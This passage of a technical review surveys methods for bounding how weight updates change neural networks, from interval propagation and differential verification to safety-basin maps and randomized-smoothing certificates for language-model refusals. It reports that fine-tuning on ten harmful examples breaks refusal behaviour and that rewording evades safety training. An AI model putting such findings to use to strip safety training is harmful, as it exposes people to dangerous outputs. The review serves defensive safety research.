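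The remaining experiments trained a linear layer on feature vectors that frozen language models produced from text. For hate speech, the layer was first trained on the Jigsaw data set, and the specification set a minimum for its balanced accuracy there (the average of its accuracies on hateful and harmless text). The layer was then updated on each of five other data sets, with features from five models. Confining the updates sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data, but in some cases the result matched or beat a method without a guarantee. A similar test moved a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. With features from three of the models, its accuracy was comparable to that method's and occasionally higher. In both tests, the certified minimum on the original task was well above a trivial level.

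With a single linear layer, interval propagation is exact for each example, but the resulting bound on average accuracy can still be loose. The bound assumes the worst weights for each example separately, whereas a real update uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose raising a weight makes one answer wrong and lowering it makes another wrong. The bound counts both as wrong, although every setting of the weight gets at least one right.

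### From a sample to all the data

Interval propagation covers only the examples it runs on, while the specification concerns all the data they represent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bridge the gap with Hoeffding's inequality. For N independently drawn examples and a score between 0 and 1, the true average is, with probability at least 1 − β, no higher than

sample average + √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

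With 10,000 held-out examples and 99% confidence, the added term is √(4.605/20,000) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. If worst-case accuracy on the sample is 90%, then at that confidence level it is at least 88.5% on the data as a whole. With 1,000 examples, the added term is 4.8 points.

The paper applies this correction to the updated model's own score on the sample, which is valid for a single model chosen without using the sample. But a box contains infinitely many weight settings, and some may score well on the sample by luck. An update trained or selected using the sample may be one of these.

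Applying the correction to the interval limit solves this problem. An example counts as an error whenever the limit can't rule out a wrong answer somewhere in the box. The resulting error rate over all the data is at least as high as the true error rate of every weight setting in the box, so one use of Hoeffding's inequality covers all of these settings, including any that future updates produce.

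The certificate is valid only if the box is fixed before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, the search can widen the box in directions that happen not to affect the sampled examples. With only one example, it could find a huge box that guarantees almost nothing about other data. Holding the sample out of the model's original training isn't enough if the search then uses it. The certificate should come from fresh examples that the search didn't use.

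Saving several boxes also requires a larger correction, because each one is another chance for the sample to be unrepresentative. The language experiments ran for 700 steps and saved a box every 20, for a total of 35. Covering all of them at 99% confidence raises the correction for 10,000 examples from 1.5 to 2.0 points. Balanced accuracy needs a larger correction when one class is rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 examples are hateful, the correction for a single box is about 2.5 points.

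These corrections all assume that future inputs come from the same source as the sample, so they don't cover other kinds of input, such as prompts that an attacker writes to cause a failure.

### Deep networks

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their limits loosen as networks become deeper and wider. A change in an early weight affects every later layer, so widening the interval around it raises the limit on the error far more than widening the interval around a late weight. The search therefore makes the intervals widest in the last layers. In a deep enough network, the early weights can barely change, and the box allows little more than an update to the last few layers, for which simpler bounds already work well. The researchers conclude that useful guarantees for large models require careful design and tuning.

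The method can use features from a language model of any size, since the features stay fixed. Certifying updates to the language model itself would be much harder, because the same uncertain values appear many times in each layer's attention and normalization. Interval propagation treats each appearance as unrelated, as it did with the two copies of h.

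## Bounding the difference between two known networks

Once the updated weights are known, a proof has to cover only the possible inputs, rather than every weight setting in a box as well. Running the old and new networks on any one input gives the exact change in output for that input. *Differential verification* is an attempt to prove that the outputs of two networks with the same layout differ by less than some ε for every input in a region, such as all images within three grey levels of a given image.

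### Tracking the difference neuron by neuron

Bounding each network's output separately and then subtracting does not account for the fact that both networks receive the same input. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, tested two leading verifiers by pairing a network with an identical copy, so the true difference was always zero. DeepPoly could not prove that the difference was small however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, took less than a second.

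ReluDiff passes intervals through both networks together. For each pair of matching neurons, it stores an interval for the old value, one for the new value and one for the difference. The difference entering a neuron is a sum over its incoming connections, split in the same way as in the perturbation lemma:

new weight × difference so far + weight change × old activation

If the total entering a neuron's ReLU changes from x to x + Δ, the neuron's output changes by ReLU(x + Δ) − ReLU(x). This difference equals Δ if both totals are positive, 0 if both are negative, and otherwise lies between 0 and Δ. The output therefore never changes by more than |Δ|, whatever the value of x.

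For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons might compute ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(0.9x). Rounding its weights to whole numbers gives ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x).

| | Old network | New network | Tracked difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0 to 2.1 | 0 to 2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Second neuron | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Output | −0.9 to 2.1 | −1 to 2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

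Subtracting the two output ranges bounds the difference between −1 − 2.1 = −3.1 and 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. Tracking the difference itself narrows this to between −0.2 and 0.2. The true range is −0.2 to 0.

Splitting the input region removes the remaining slack. When x is negative, every ReLU outputs zero and the difference is 0. When x is positive, the first neuron falls by up to 0.1 and the second rises by up to 0.1, so the output falls by up to 0.2. ReluDiff splits the region whenever its first pass is inconclusive, along the input that most influences the difference between the networks. Splitting can also work when the networks are bounded separately, but it takes far more pieces. On one group of 42 tasks, ReluDiff checked about 66,000 pieces and ReluVal more than 66 million.

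### Results on small networks

Paulsen and colleagues compared 49 networks with copies whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16, which typically changes a weight by less than 0.1%. Most of the networks came from ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft, and have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The others recognize handwritten digits or classify human activity from phone sensors. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and the better of the two competing tools proved 413.

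On the digit networks, the proofs quickly became harder as network size grew. ReluDiff had to prove that the score of the target digit changed by less than 1, on a scale that typically ran from −10 to 10, when every pixel could move by up to 3 grey levels out of 255. It succeeded on all 100 images in 78 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, but on only 22 images for one with four layers of 1,024.

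Much of ReluDiff's slack comes from neurons whose totals may be positive or negative, where it replaces a formula in the inputs with two fixed numbers. If Δ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, the fixed limits on the change in the ReLU's output are −0.4 and 0.4. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) uses ½(Δ − 0.4) and ½(Δ + 0.4) instead. These limits still depend on the inputs, so parts of them can cancel in later layers. NeuroDiff also gives some uncertain differences their own symbols, so an error that reaches the output by two routes can cancel. In a small worked example, analyzing the two networks separately put the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, ReluDiff put it between −3.11 and 2.56, and NeuroDiff put it between −1.65 and 1.18.

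On the largest digit network, NeuroDiff handled changes of up to 6 grey levels in every pixel, whereas an improved version of ReluDiff began to have difficulty at 4. When 24 randomly chosen pixels could take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 tasks and the improved ReluDiff proved one. For the aircraft networks, Paulsen and Wang tightened the permitted difference from 0.05 to 0.01, on scores ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. They report 138 proofs for NeuroDiff and 91 for the improved ReluDiff.

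### Coarser rounding

Rounding weights to 16 bits is a mild change, but hardware for small devices often uses 8 bits or fewer and rounds the activations too. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds the combined error from rounding both. Rounded activations add a new error at every neuron and have a maximum value, so the number of cases at each pair of neurons rises from 9 to 18. In the paper's small example, the largest error over the input region is 0.044 when only the weights are rounded and 0.067 when both are.

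QEBVerif first tracks the difference between the two networks. If that fails, it writes both as a set of linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and passes them to a solver that searches for an input that breaks the limit. The second stage gives a definite answer if it finishes. Zhang and colleagues tested rounding to between 4 and 10 bits on the aircraft networks and on digit networks with up to two layers of 512 neurons. Difference tracking alone proved 60% of the tasks. Both stages together settled 89%, with an hour allowed for each task.

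They did not run the second stage on their largest digit network, which has four layers of 1,024 neurons and about 4 million weights. Every pixel could again move by 3 grey levels, and the permitted error ranged from 1 to 8. Difference tracking proved 27 of 150 tasks at 8 bits and one at 4 bits. Its bounds were still far tighter than those from separate analysis, with an average computed error range 6.2 wide at 8 bits, compared with 226. Some of the unproved tasks may be false, because coarse rounding can cause large errors, so the low success rate alone doesn't measure how loose the bounds are.

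### From similar scores to the same answer

For a classifier, the main question is usually whether the top answer stays the same. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding this for two ReLU networks is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows an efficient general method for showing that none exists. Ordinary verification of a single network is equally hard.

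They also found that tracking differences doesn't help prove that the top answer stays the same. A large input region usually contains inputs whose top two answers nearly tie, so the proof fails even if the difference bound is tight.

Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same answer only where the old network gives its top answer a probability of at least δ. In that case, the top logit leads every other by at least

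ln(δ / (1 − δ))

which is 2.2 for δ = 90% and 4.6 for δ = 99%. If tracking shows that no gap between two logits changes by more than 2, every input that the old network classifies with at least 90% confidence keeps its answer. This condition excludes near-ties without listing the inputs in advance, so the guarantee can cover much larger regions than small neighbourhoods of chosen images.

Their tool, VeryDiff, proved 327% more of these confidence-based tasks than α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. Its median speed-up was more than 300-fold on pruned networks that classify jets of particles for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the old network was unsure. The old network can also be wrong when it is 99% confident, and the proof then shows that the new network makes the same mistake.

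### Certifying that an edit removed a skill

When an update is meant to change behaviour, a small difference is the wrong target. An edit that removes a dangerous skill, for example, should change the model's outputs on some inputs and keep them correct on others. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) certifies these two effects separately. It proves that the score indicating the unwanted skill never rises above zero for any input in one region, and that the score for a skill worth keeping still has the right sign throughout other regions. The edits include switching off neurons or attention heads, setting single weights to zero, and adding a fixed vector to the activations.

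BlockCert, a 2025 method, bounds how far an edit moves a model's outputs on a finite set of recorded prompts. An edit meant to remove an unwanted skill can move the outputs a long way without removing it, or move them only slightly and still damage other skills.

No deterministic test that observes only outputs on finitely many inputs can establish that a skill has been removed, even if it chooses each input based on earlier results. Three extra ReLUs can create a narrow bump between the tested points, where the skill survives. One model built this way passed 40,401 tests on a grid, yet a solver found an input that still triggered the skill. Ordinary training produced three similar cases among 160 models with four or five inputs. The proof doesn't cover random testing, but in those three models the surviving region probably made up less than 1.5 millionths of the input space, so random tests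 would rarely hit it.

For exact proofs, Uddin and colleagues convert every weight to a fraction and use a solver to search for a counterexample. The solver cannot represent softmax exactly, so they built a transformer that uses simple threshold gates instead. It is 8 units wide, with two attention heads and six-token sequences. They proved that the removed skill stays absent for every token sequence, even with noise of up to 0.016 added to the embeddings (the vectors representing the tokens). The edited model keeps the other skill with noise of up to 0.013, down from 0.034 before the edit.

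The researchers tested the limits of the exact method by trying to prove one property of unedited models of several sizes, allowing five minutes for each attempt.

| Width | Heads | Tokens | Without noise | With noise of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | Timed out |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | Timed out |
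| 16 | 2 | 8 | Timed out | Timed out |

The inconclusive results, unlike the timeouts, come from the way the method avoids checking every token sequence. It lets each position hold any weighted mixture of tokens, which covers all the real sequences but also many inputs that can never occur. At eight tokens, this larger set was too loose an approximation for a proof.

For a transformer with ordinary softmax and layer normalization (two layers, four heads and a width of 64), the paper switches to bounds similar to interval propagation, which are sound but not exact. The removal certificate holds for noise of up to 0.0091, and an attack first broke the claim at 0.03. For the preserved skill, the two certified limits were 0.0079 and 0.0098, and attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1. The true limits lie between the certified values and those at which attacks succeeded.

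### What this means for language models

In that softmax model, replacing one token with its nearest neighbour moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified noise limit for removal. The certified region around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt. The certificate covers small disturbances to the numbers inside the model but not rewording, which is how people usually try to get around safety training.

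Checking every prompt individually is infeasible even for short prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ prompts of six tokens. A proof has to cover a larger region that contains them all. The exact method did this with its mixtures, but it already failed at eight tokens in a model 8 units wide. Language models are commonly thousands of units wide and process thousands of tokens.

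Difference tracking suits fine-tuning in one respect, because the old and new weights are usually close. But ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and QEBVerif were built for plain layered networks. In attention, an update changes the queries, keys and values together, and the difference between two products includes a term for both factors changing at once. A useful bound would need to keep all these differences small through dozens of layers. Even for plain ReLU networks with four layers of 1,024 neurons, most verification attempts failed when every pixel could vary.

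These methods are more practical for small classifiers that take a language model's frozen features as input, such as the hate-speech filters in the previous section. The last-layer bound is enough if only a final linear layer has changed, and difference tracking can handle classifiers with a few hidden layers. Either proof applies only to the filter's response to those features, not to what the language model writes.

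The lack of a precise specification is a separate obstacle. Uddin and colleagues removed skills that have exact definitions, such as detecting whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks, and they acknowledge that real harmful capabilities have no such rule to check against. Differential verification avoids this problem by using the old network as the specification, but it then also preserves the old network's faults.

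## Sharpness measures and maps of behaviour around a trained model

Proofs do not yet scale to full language models, so researchers usually measure how a trained network responds to small weight changes. Some summarize how much the loss rises in a number called sharpness. Others plot a behaviour, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, against the distance the weights have moved.

### Four measures of sharpness

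Let L(θ) be the average loss on a chosen data set. *Average sharpness* is the expected rise in loss when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ:

E[L(θ + Δθ)] − L(θ)

*Worst-case sharpness* is the largest rise that any update of length at most ρ can cause:

max L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ), over all Δθ with ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ρ

The other two measures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) relates these measures to average and worst-case sharpness for small ρ. At a minimum of the loss, average sharpness is about ½ρ² times the trace, and worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times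 the largest eigenvalue. Away from a minimum, the gradient adds about ρ times its length to the worst case but cancels out of the average.

A network with two weights, u = 2 and v = 3, has output uv and loss ½(uv − 6)². The Hessian of the loss at these weights has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), with eigenvalues 13 and 0. For ρ = 0.1, the estimated worst-case sharpness is 0.065, and the true value is about 0.067. Average sharpness is also about 0.065, because the Hessian's trace is 13 too.

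The two measures use ρ differently, however. Noise of standard deviation ρ in each of n weights has a length of about ρ√n, so here it moves the weights √2 times as far. At equal lengths, the worst case exceeds the average by a factor of

n × largest eigenvalue / trace

That is 2 in the example and 7 million in a network with 7 billion weights whose loss curves equally in 1,000 directions and not at all in the rest.

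### How SAM trains for flatness

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Each training step uses two gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ and move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, return to θ, and update the weights using this second gradient.

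SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Its effect can be seen in two valleys, a narrow one with loss 50w² and a wide one with loss ½w². The ordinary gradient is 1 at w = 0.01 in the narrow valley and at w = 1 in the wide one. With ρ = 0.05, SAM's second gradient is 6 in the narrow valley and 1.05 in the wide one. SAM's steps in the narrow valley are therefore much larger, which makes it harder for training to settle there.

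SAM only approximates the worst case, because it takes a single step in the steepest direction at θ. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, note that SAM with one example per batch, a small learning rate and a small ρ provably favours a low trace, and so reduces average sharpness in that setting.

### What sharpness leaves out

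Sharpness describes average loss on chosen data. If an update raises the loss on one prompt in 10,000 from 0.1 to 10, the average rises by about 0.001, even if the model now answers that prompt with instructions for making a weapon. A prompt outside the data set does not affect the measure.

Researchers also estimate worst-case sharpness by searching for the highest loss near the trained weights. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) ran ten iterations of an optimizer for this search. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that 20 steps of a newer method were typically enough for the result to settle. Both searches give a lower bound on the true worst case, so they can't provide a guarantee, which requires an upper bound.

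Low sharpness can also reflect high confidence. Once a classifier labels all its training data correctly, scaling up its logits drives both the loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted class.

### Does sharpness predict generalization?

Most research on sharpness is about whether flat minima go with better accuracy on new data. One argument for this link is that weights in a flat region need fewer digits to specify, and models with shorter descriptions tend to generalize better.

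Keskar and colleagues provided early evidence linking sharp minima to lower test accuracy. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training data. Training accuracy was similar, but the large-batch networks were up to 5 percentage points less accurate on test data, and their minima were generally ten to a hundred times sharper. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes other researchers' challenge to this explanation, which traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and closed it by adjusting that number.

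Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the link between sharpness and test error on newer models, mainly using *adaptive sharpness*, which allows larger changes to larger weights. They ranked models by sharpness and by test error, then computed a correlation that is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

- Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
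- Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, flatter models consistently did worse on unusual images such as sketches.
- Among 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds, it never exceeded 0.04, although error on one test ranged from 45% to 95%.

Among small image classifiers, sharpness predicted test error well for ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but across all the ResNets with at most 1% training error, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with test error. A high learning rate tends to produce flatter minima, which can help when training from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can also damage useful features the model already has.

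Wen and colleagues showed that even the flattest solution can fail to generalize. They trained two-layer networks to multiply the first two entries of a list of +1s and −1s. Without biases in the first layer, every flattest solution generalizes, given enough examples. With biases, one of the flattest solutions memorizes the training examples and gets every other input wrong, and SAM failed to generalize in their experiments. When they added a simplified form of layer normalization, SAM found solutions that generalized even though flat memorizing solutions still existed, so something other than flatness must explain its success.

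Later work has further weakened the case for flatness. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that common aids to generalization, including SAM, often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy and robustness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that the minima reached with large data sets look sharp when measured on smaller data sets, yet outperform all the flat minima found in the study. SAM is still used, however. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies it to language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and reports that it counteracts the tendency of such training to narrow the range of answers a model gives.

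This debate offers at best indirect evidence about the effects of updating a model, because generalization concerns how a model with fixed weights handles new inputs. Maps of behaviour directly address what happens when the weights change.

### Safety basins

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) maps how four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights respond to harmful requests as their weights move. The researchers drew a random direction, scaled its part in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and moved the weights along it by up to half that size either way. At each point they gave the model 80 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. The attack success rate is the share of replies that contain no standard refusal phrase.

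In all four models, the rate stayed near its original level for some distance and then jumped. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a *safety basin*. It also appeared when they used another set of prompts and when a second language model judged the replies. A 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

Attack success rates in the outer part of such a map can be misleading. At the farthest points, LLaMA2 produced gibberish, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Halfway out in one direction, the model wrote fluently and began a tutorial on spreading viruses, while at the same distance in the opposite direction it still refused.

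Peng and colleagues summarize a map with the *VISAGE* score:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate)

The average covers points spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 times the layers' sizes, leaving out any where every attack succeeds. Peng and colleagues then average the scores from three random directions. A higher score is meant to indicate a safer model, but leaving out those points makes VISAGE mostly a measure of depth. A model that refuses everything inside its basin and nothing outside would score 100 however narrow the basin was. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest adding a measure of width.

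The score also depends on the inputs. Removing the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21, even though the weights did not change.

One test of whether VISAGE predicts the risk from fine-tuning used two models, LLaMA2, which scored 85.3, and Vicuna, which scored 73.3. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate on 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2% for LLaMA2 and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna. LLaMA2 ended with the lower rate, as predicted, but it was hardly protected, and two models are too few to establish a trend. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nevertheless describes models with higher scores as needing more harmful data to break. The score is also used to compare repair methods. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports 56.1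 for its own method on a fine-tuned Qwen model, higher than three alternatives.

Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones kept both models' attack success rates close to their original levels. Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety if it stays in the basin. This is true almost by definition if the basin means all the weights at which the model is safe, but it does not follow from a map of random directions, which covers only a thin slice of those weights. *AsFT* (2025), for instance, formally defines the basin on a plane spanned by two random directions.

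### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues extended these maps to other abilities and directions. They tested instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and AdvBench (safety).

The random maps were made by adding Gaussian noise to all the weights. Each ability had its own basin. Qwen's mathematics score stayed at 0.84 up to a noise level of 0.0015 per weight, while its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. Mistral's safety basin was much smaller than its general-knowledge basin. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

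To check whether the few directions they plotted were typical, they drew 100,000 random samples for Qwen2.5-7B and computed a 99% confidence interval. They found that more than 90% of directions leave its AdvBench score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01, as reported in the first section, and 65% do at 0.02. The exact scale is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the size of the same safety basin as 0.003.

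The worst-case maps come from using gradient steps to search for the most damaging weight change of the same length as the random noise. Every ability had already collapsed at the smallest step plotted, so the collapse could begin much closer to the original weights than the plot shows.

The fine-tuning maps follow the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, extended to the same length. As described in the first section, the developers' own update to Qwen behaved much like noise, and ten steps on harmful data quickly destroyed safety. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, fell between these two, with a narrower and sharper basin.

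Chen and colleagues also compared training on insecure code with training on secure code. Earlier research had found that a model trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure-code direction. General knowledge held up equally well along both directions, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the difference.

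The distances show how little length alone reveals:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Developers' own update | 152 |
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |

The harmful run moved the weights the shortest distance, so by that measure it is the deepest inside the basin. Chen and colleagues use the basin's radius as a guide to which updates are safe, but the radius applies only to updates in directions that resemble noise.

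### Why random tests miss the worst case

A random change to n weights typically has about 1/√n of its length along any one direction chosen in advance, such as the worst one. This is the same factor as in the first section. For 7 billion weights, it is about one part in 84,000, so noise of length 251 moves the weights only about 0.003 along the worst direction. We therefore learn almost nothing from a test with that noise about what happens farther along that direction.

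Drawing more samples hardly helps. The chance that a random direction has even 1% of its length along the worst direction is below e^(−n/20,000), or less than one in 10^152,000. Even if all 100,000 samples had been harmless, the 99% confidence interval for the share of harmful directions would still have extended to about 0.005%, vastly more than the share that points anywhere near the worst one.

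The same holds if many directions are harmful. If harm depends on k of the n dimensions, a random update of length r typically moves the weights only r√(k/n) within those k dimensions. With k = 1,000, noise of length 251 moves the weights by 0.095 in those dimensions. Training that changed only those dimensions could move the weights as far within them with an update of length 0.095, more than 2,000 times shorter than the noise.

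Keskar and colleagues saw a milder form of this in small networks. For one image classifier, searching over all the weights gave a sharpness of 925, while searching only 100 random dimensions gave 25. They estimated that the loss around sharp minima rose steeply in only about 5% of the dimensions.

To plot the path of fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues needed to use the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. A random direction is nearly at right angles to that path, so a map drawn along random directions would hardly show the model moving.

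### Flat scores over changing probabilities

The basins that Chen and colleagues found appear when a benchmark scores each answer as pass or fail. On a benchmark based on the probabilities the model assigns, the curve was smooth, with no flat floor or sudden edge. A pass-or-fail score stays constant until enough probability has shifted to change an answer, just as a classifier's answer stays the same until its margin reaches zero.

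Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold effect is only part of the explanation. They sent the same request for help hacking a government database to ten versions of Qwen, nine of them with added noise. Each version always output its most likely next token, so only the noise could change the reply. The noise changed some of the tokens, but every version still refused.

The threshold still matters for safety. Suppose an update lowers the probability that a model begins its reply with a refusal from 99.99% to 90%. A test that always takes the most likely token records a refusal before and after the update. If the deployed model samples its tokens randomly, as chatbots often do, the share of replies that don't begin with a refusal rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Peng and colleagues also used settings that remove this randomness, so their maps can miss the same kind of change.

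### Training for wider basins

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin by adding Gaussian noise to the weights at every training step. They suggest that the damage noise does to a model is an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. (They also prove a limit for models that run with added noise, which the next section covers.)

The experiments tested the idea on small language models with 127 million weights. The table gives the loss on the original kind of training text, first after adding random noise of length 225 to the weights, then after fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text, which moved the weights by 2.25.

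| Training method | Original loss | After noise | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.13 |
| SAM | 3.08 | 3.32 | 4.47 |
| Added noise | 3.11 | 3.19 | 4.55 |

Both special methods made the model more resistant to noise and to fine-tuning. But in every row, fine-tuning did more damage than noise while moving the weights only a hundredth as far. Resistance to noise may help predict which model will forget less, but it does not limit the damage from fine-tuning that moves the weights the same distance as the noise, even when the new data is harmless.

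## Guarantees from adding random noise to the weights

Testing a model with random noise shows little about the worst update. But if every reply comes from a randomly disturbed copy of the weights, a short proof bounds how much any update, even the worst, can change the average result. This technique is called *randomized smoothing*, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses it to certify classifiers against changes to their inputs. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) adds the noise to the weights instead, and Chen and colleagues used the same approach to bound the damage from fine-tuning a language model.

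### Why averaging limits the effect of an update

Let S(θ) be any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model with weights θ refuses. The smoothed score is the average of S(θ + ε) over random ε, where ε is a vector of independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each weight.

S itself can jump when the weights change only slightly. Suppose a model has a single weight w and is safe (S = 1) when w is below 0 and unsafe (S = 0) otherwise. S then drops from 1 to 0 as soon as w reaches 0. The smoothed score is the probability that w plus the noise is below 0, which falls gradually as w rises. The rate at which it falls is never more than the height of the noise's bell curve at its peak, which is 1/(√(2π)σ), or about 0.4/σ.

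The same limit holds for billions of weights. An update of length r moves the centre of the noise by r in one direction. In all the perpendicular directions, the noise has the same distribution before and after. Along the direction of the update, it has standard deviation σ however many weights there are, so the problem reduces to two bell curves of width σ whose centres are r apart. If p is the old smoothed score, this gives

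new smoothed score ≥ p − r/(√(2π)σ)

A tighter version comes from finding the worst possible score function. To make the new average as low as possible while keeping the old one at p, the function should equal 1 where the noise was most likely before the update relative to after it, and 0 elsewhere. That ratio falls steadily along the direction of the update, so the worst function is a cliff: 1 up to some point and 0 beyond it. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The cliff must then stand at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the old weights, and the update moves the centre r closer to it:

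new smoothed score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This is the best possible bound that uses only p, r and σ, because the cliff attains it. The proof treats the network as a black box, so it needs no layer norms, Jacobian or limit on depth.

### The numbers for a language model

Chen and colleagues applied the formulas to Qwen2.5-7B, using its refusals of AdvBench's harmful requests as the score. They used σ = 0.003 and a smoothed score of at least 0.9, estimated by sampling. The table gives the score that each formula guarantees after an update.

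| Length of update | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the tighter guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of 1.28 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0038. At a score of 0.5, the model could still comply with half of the harmful requests. The guarantee stays within one percentage point of 0.9 only for updates shorter than about 0.00017. Chen and colleagues give the size of the "guaranteed region" as 0.01, but at that distance their formula guarantees a score of only 0.02.

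The model has about 7.6 billion weights, so the noise has length 0.003 × √(7.6 billion) ≈ 260, which is about 68,000 times the radius of 0.0038. (The figure of 251 in the previous section assumes 7 billion weights.) Such a gap is normal for the method, because only the tiny part of the noise that lies along the update protects against it.

If a distance of 0.0038 is spread evenly over all the weights, each weight can change by about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Language models commonly store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart, so rounding would remove a change of 4 × 10⁻⁸ to a weight of that size.

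### How far real fine-tuning moves

The table compares the radius of 0.0038 with the update lengths from the previous section. It also lists the distance Chen and colleagues measured between the base and chat models.

| Change to the weights | Length | Multiple of radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 | 18 |
| Alpaca instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
| Alpaca instructions, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
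| From the base model to the chat model | 26 | 6,800 |
| Developers' later update of the chat model | 152 | 40,000 |

The bound is vacuous for all of these. Even for the shortest, the guaranteed score is below 10⁻¹¹⁰. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region and call the guarantee loose.

Measurements in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) support the larger figures. Turning a base model into a chat model changed the weight matrices by an average of 1.5% of their Frobenius norm in Qwen2.5-7B, 4.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.6% in Mistral-7B. If a typical Qwen weight is about 0.02, the full weight vector has length 1,740, and 1.5% of that is 26, which matches the distance in the table. The certified radius is about 0.0002% of that length.

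A better estimate of p would not make the radius large enough to cover the ten harmful steps. Even if all 100,000 noisy samples had refused, the radius would rise only to about 0.012. Covering the ten steps would require a failure rate below about 10⁻¹²³, which no feasible number of tests could establish.

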